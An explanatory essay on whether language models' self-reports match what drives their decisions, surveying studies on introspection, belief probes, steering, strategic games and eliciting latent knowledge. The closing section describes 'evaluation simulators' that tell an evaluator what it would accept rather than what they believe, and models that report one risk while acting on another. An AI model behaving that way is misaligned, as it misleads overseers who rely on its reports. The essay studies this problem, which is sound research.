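Testing whether a model can explain its decisions requires knowing what drives them, so Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into the models they tested. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, training them further on examples of choosing between products on behalf of fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. The preference weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, and this rose to about 0.75 after training in self-report.

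Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose internal workings are open to inspection. Each character judged a product by five attributes according to the formula:

utility = sum over attributes of weight × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

One character, Gregor Samsa, was choosing a washing machine. Suppose his weight on quietness is 3 and his weight on capacity is 1. If one machine is quieter than another by half the possible range but smaller by the whole range, he gains 1.5 from the quiet and loses 1 from the size, so he chooses the quieter one. The training examples showed only such choices, not the weights. Because the weights were random, a model could not guess them from common sense.

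The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked the model for its weights in separate conversations. Partway through training, the largest model already chose well, and the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately, and two of them reported weights that were negatively correlated with those implied by their choices.

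A good correlation could still arise without introspection at the time of the choice. While learning to choose for Gregor Samsa, a model may also have stored the fact that he cares about noise, and it may recall it when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. The models were also describing a character's preferences, which may be easier than describing their own.

For a choice model, recall is not a problem if the stored fact also drives the choices. If choosing and describing relied on separate stores, later training could change the choices without changing the description. Evidence on this comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same choices, so that only one model in each pair reported its weights accurately. They then estimated how much each component of the newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting.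 The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

In another experiment, the researchers changed where a model could store the preferences. A Qwen3 model with 40 layers, which are successive stages of processing, reported its preference weights poorly when training could alter all 40. Its reports were markedly better when the researchers let training alter only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough to be used by the later layers that put information into words.

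These results are strong evidence that a model's account of its decisions is not always invented. But they concern preferences that stay fixed over thousands of examples, rather than probabilities. A belief about one patient exists only while the model is working on that patient, so training cannot have stored it.

### Clues that an outsider could use

Some researchers have tested whether models can report temporary states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines several positive results and finds that most of the evidence is weaker than it looked.

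In one of these tests, Ji-An and colleagues sorted short texts into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The researchers gave the model some texts labelled by group, and it then labelled new ones with fair success. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any layer of the model had processed it, and these did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the texts' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

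Another test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, dealt with beliefs directly. They gave models false statements, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and used the models' activations to measure how strongly each one still favoured Paris. The models then had to predict which of three groups the measurement fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time about the strength of its original belief. A classifier given only the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" was right 50 percent of the time. The model could therefore have reached its score without consulting its own state, though the result doesn't prove that it did so.

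Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect a change to their activations when the text stays the same. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capitals, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They did so before the concept had influenced anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

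Singh and colleagues accept that this requires privileged access but doubt that the models recognise an intervention as such. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without anyone intervening on its activations. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, as if they had detected only that something was unusual. The Claude models might have done better, but only Anthropic, which develops them, has access to their activations.

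Singh and colleagues also require that an AI model represent facts about its own state, such as "I was guessing". This is a reasonable condition for full introspection, but economists don't need it. A stated risk of 30 percent is useful in a choice model if it depends on the same internal state as the decision, whether or not the AI model represents that state as its own.

### Reading a belief from activations

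If models cannot reliably describe their internal states, researchers can try to read those states directly. They run the model on many cases with known answers, record its activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answers from them. A common form is:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + ...)))

- h1, h2 and so on are the activations at one point in the model.
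- b and the weights w1, w2 and so on are the numbers that training adjusts.

On a new case, the probe turns the model's activations into a probability without asking the model anything.

The main weakness of this method is that the probe learns from the researcher's labels, so it finds whatever information in the activations best predicts them, even if the model never uses it. Suppose a researcher trained a probe on whether the overconfident medical agent's diagnoses were correct. The probe would learn to put their average chance of being right at about 90 percent. That probability would be accurate, but it would not show that the agent acts as though the figure were 99 percent.

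The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate, meaning it generally tracks the truth, and coherent, so that the values for a statement and its negation fit together. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across different subjects. The model should also use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does. Training a probe tends to secure accuracy, because the labels are the true answers. The causal reading depends on use, and testing for use requires an intervention.

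In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes to check models' reports about their own moods, rather than their beliefs. During conversations, they asked eight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They took one reading from the probe for that mood over the model's last response before the question, and another as the model began to answer. Among the combinations of model and mood with a clear positive relationship, the earlier reading explained 2 percent of the variation in the ratings and the later one explained 13.6 percent.

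The question itself had changed the state. Compared with an ordinary next message, it moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. This complicates asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, because the state the model describes may exist only in the conversation that contains the question. Probabilities may vary less between conversations than moods do, because both conversations contain the same description of the patient.

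Martorell and Bianchi also used steering, which adds a probe's direction to the activations to push the model towards one state. This changed the ratings the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and mood, so the ratings depend on something inside the model. But a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own mood in only 9 of the 32. A rating of happiness, for example, may mostly reflect interest, so a causal link from an internal state to a report is not enough to show that the report describes that state.

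### Probed beliefs, stated beliefs and actions

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probe readings, models' statements and models' actions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played simple two-action games for many rounds, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who does not know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent would choose each action, and asked the models about the same facts.

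The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five comparisons. To check whether the probes were computing the answers themselves, the researchers trained similar classifiers on the raw information in the prompt. These classifiers were near chance at predicting an opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the models' activations must have contained some work towards those answers. But the classifiers did almost as well as the probes at predicting how often the opponent would choose each action. That prediction mostly requires counting past moves, which the probe may have done itself.

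In about 95 percent of the two-action games, the best response to the probed belief would have earned more than Llama's own play. Llama achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play. For example, if random play earned 5 points a round and the best play earned 7, Llama would have earned about 5.7. Acting on the probed belief would have captured 96 percent of the remaining improvement.

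The 95 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the study scored each model by the probabilities it gave to both actions. Any model that gives the worse action some probability would earn more by never choosing it. The researchers report that the conclusion also held when they counted only the more probable action.

A bad move does not always mean that a model ignored its belief. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. If the researchers drew them independently, one action was better in about half of the games whatever the opponent did. In their sample prompt, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent, while A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A player who chooses A there has failed to compare payoffs, and a better belief would not help. The models also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response to the probed belief, they often gave it a probability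 above 0.9, but when B was the best response, they gave B much less. When the researchers relabelled the actions, the models still favoured the one labelled A.

The models could sometimes play well without a belief that a probe could find. In one version of the games, a model could identify its opponent's type only by working out the equilibrium of each of two payoff tables, and the probes' accuracy was sometimes close to chance. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often in this version than in an easier one that described the two types' strategies. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the payoffs and the record of past moves.

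None of these comparisons changes a belief, so they cannot show whether beliefs cause actions. To test this, the researchers steered the models towards a particular belief and checked whether their choices moved closer to those they made when that belief was true. In the two-action games, this happened in around 70 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. It happened about half the time for gpt-oss in poker and for all the models in The Chameleon.

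The result for the two-action games only weakly supports the causal reading. The models may make little use of their beliefs, or the probe's direction may capture only part of the belief they use. Steering also requires the same assumption as an instrumental variable, that it affects the choice only by changing the belief. But a direction in a model's activations could easily encode something else that also affects the choice.

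The researchers then wrote the probed belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal and reduced the bias towards A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. The result shows that a sentence about the opponent can influence a choice, but not that the model was already using that belief before it was added to the prompt.

Newer models may act more consistently with their stated beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

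### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A model's written reasoning lets researchers follow a belief as it develops. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) does this for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. The model faced five opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose at random. Another copied the model's previous move, and the last cooperated until the model defected, after which it defected in every round.

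The researchers cut each piece of reasoning off after every sentence and asked the model what kind of opponent it was facing and what move it would make. They asked each question on a separate copy of the unfinished reasoning, so the answers did not affect what the model wrote next. The stated belief typically settled 29 percent of the way through the reasoning against an opponent who always defected, and 88 percent of the way through against one who copied the model's moves. The intended action typically settled at 98 percent, and changes in the belief predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse.

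The belief settled before the action, as we would expect if the belief caused the action, but this is only a correlation. The model usually reviewed the history, then identified the opponent, then calculated payoffs. Reasoning in that order would settle the belief first even if the action depended on the history alone. Against the random opponent, the model identified the opponent correctly only 26 percent of the time, yet gave the best action a probability of 87 percent. Defecting is the best response to that opponent and also what the model tended to do when it was unsure.

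As an intervention, the researchers deleted individual sentences and measured how far this changed the model's predictions for the rest of the text. In one game, deleting the sentence stating that the opponent had been cooperating consistently affected later sentences in which the model's belief settled. This shows that the written reasoning affects the text that follows. But deleting a sentence removes evidence and wording along with any belief, and the researchers measured the effect on the later text, not on the final move.

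A sharper test would replace the model's conclusion instead of deleting it. A researcher could change "the opponent always cooperates" to "the opponent copies my last move", leave the record of play unchanged, and let the model continue. If the belief drives the action, the model should defect less often. The model might also correct the new sentence because it doesn't fit the record, so the researcher would have to ask for the belief again before recording the move.

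### Why feedback cannot guarantee honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a common kind of training cannot guarantee that a model will be honest, so developers may not be able to avoid these problems by training for honesty. They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, with points for facts about the world, the system's decisions and its reward.

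In one example, a system reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements, but nobody has recorded whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, so the reward can depend only on what an evaluator, such as a person checking the answers, believes about it.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value z:

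P(Y = y given what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = z given what the system observes)

These are the system's own probabilities, so an honest answer can be wrong.

A system might instead learn to give the answer that the evaluator would consider correct. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer checks a system's verdicts on 1,000 pieces of code and never makes a mistake. An evaluation simulator and an honest system that can judge the code would both earn full marks, so the engineer couldn't use the marks to tell them apart. If they were later given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system would call it faulty, while the simulator would call it correct.

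The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training procedure may produce any system that performs optimally on the training cases. Under these assumptions, the procedure may produce an evaluation simulator. A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, then every system that gets the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator, because a system gets more reward for agreeing with a mistaken evaluator than for being right.

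The framework also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. Finally, it assumes that the system has a single model of the world that defines its beliefs. That last assumption is doubtful for some real systems, because in experiments training improved a small model's reports but barely changed its decisions. Relaxing the assumption would make an honest answer harder to define and would not make honesty easier to guarantee.

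The main theorem shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not that one is likely. Real training procedures are not equally likely to produce every system that performs well, and if they tend to produce honest ones, the theorem does not apply. It also does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers.

Friedl and colleagues also do not directly address stated probabilities. They consider systems that assert a single answer, such as "the sun is shining", and distinguish their problem from the one that proper scoring rules solve. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for an agent that will be scored and already wants a high score. They ask what a system will do after training, when its answers are no longer scored.

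However, a similar problem seems to arise for probabilities whenever the evaluator's records can be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to a patient having a disease that doctors often miss, and a 20 percent probability to the records showing it. If the quadratic rule takes the record as the outcome, reporting 90 percent scores 0.35 on average and reporting 20 percent scores 0.84. The rule is still proper, but the event it scores is the doctor's entry in the records. This hardly matters for rain or election results, where the record is almost always right. It matters most for questions that nobody can check, where a model's beliefs would be most useful to know.

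A model that reports the doctor's likely opinion may still act on its own opinion. If it reports a 20 percent risk but keeps ordering further tests, its decisions contain information missing from its reports, and it fails the test of sufficiency. But to run the sufficiency test, a researcher needs to know which patients were really ill.

Probes can have the same difficulty. A probe trained only on cases that the doctors got right may learn to read what a doctor would conclude instead of what the model believes, since the two agree in all those cases. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of choosing and reporting is more promising because it does not require labels for the correct answer. However, they tried it only on preferences they had trained into the models, so it would first have to work on beliefs about cases where the truth is known.
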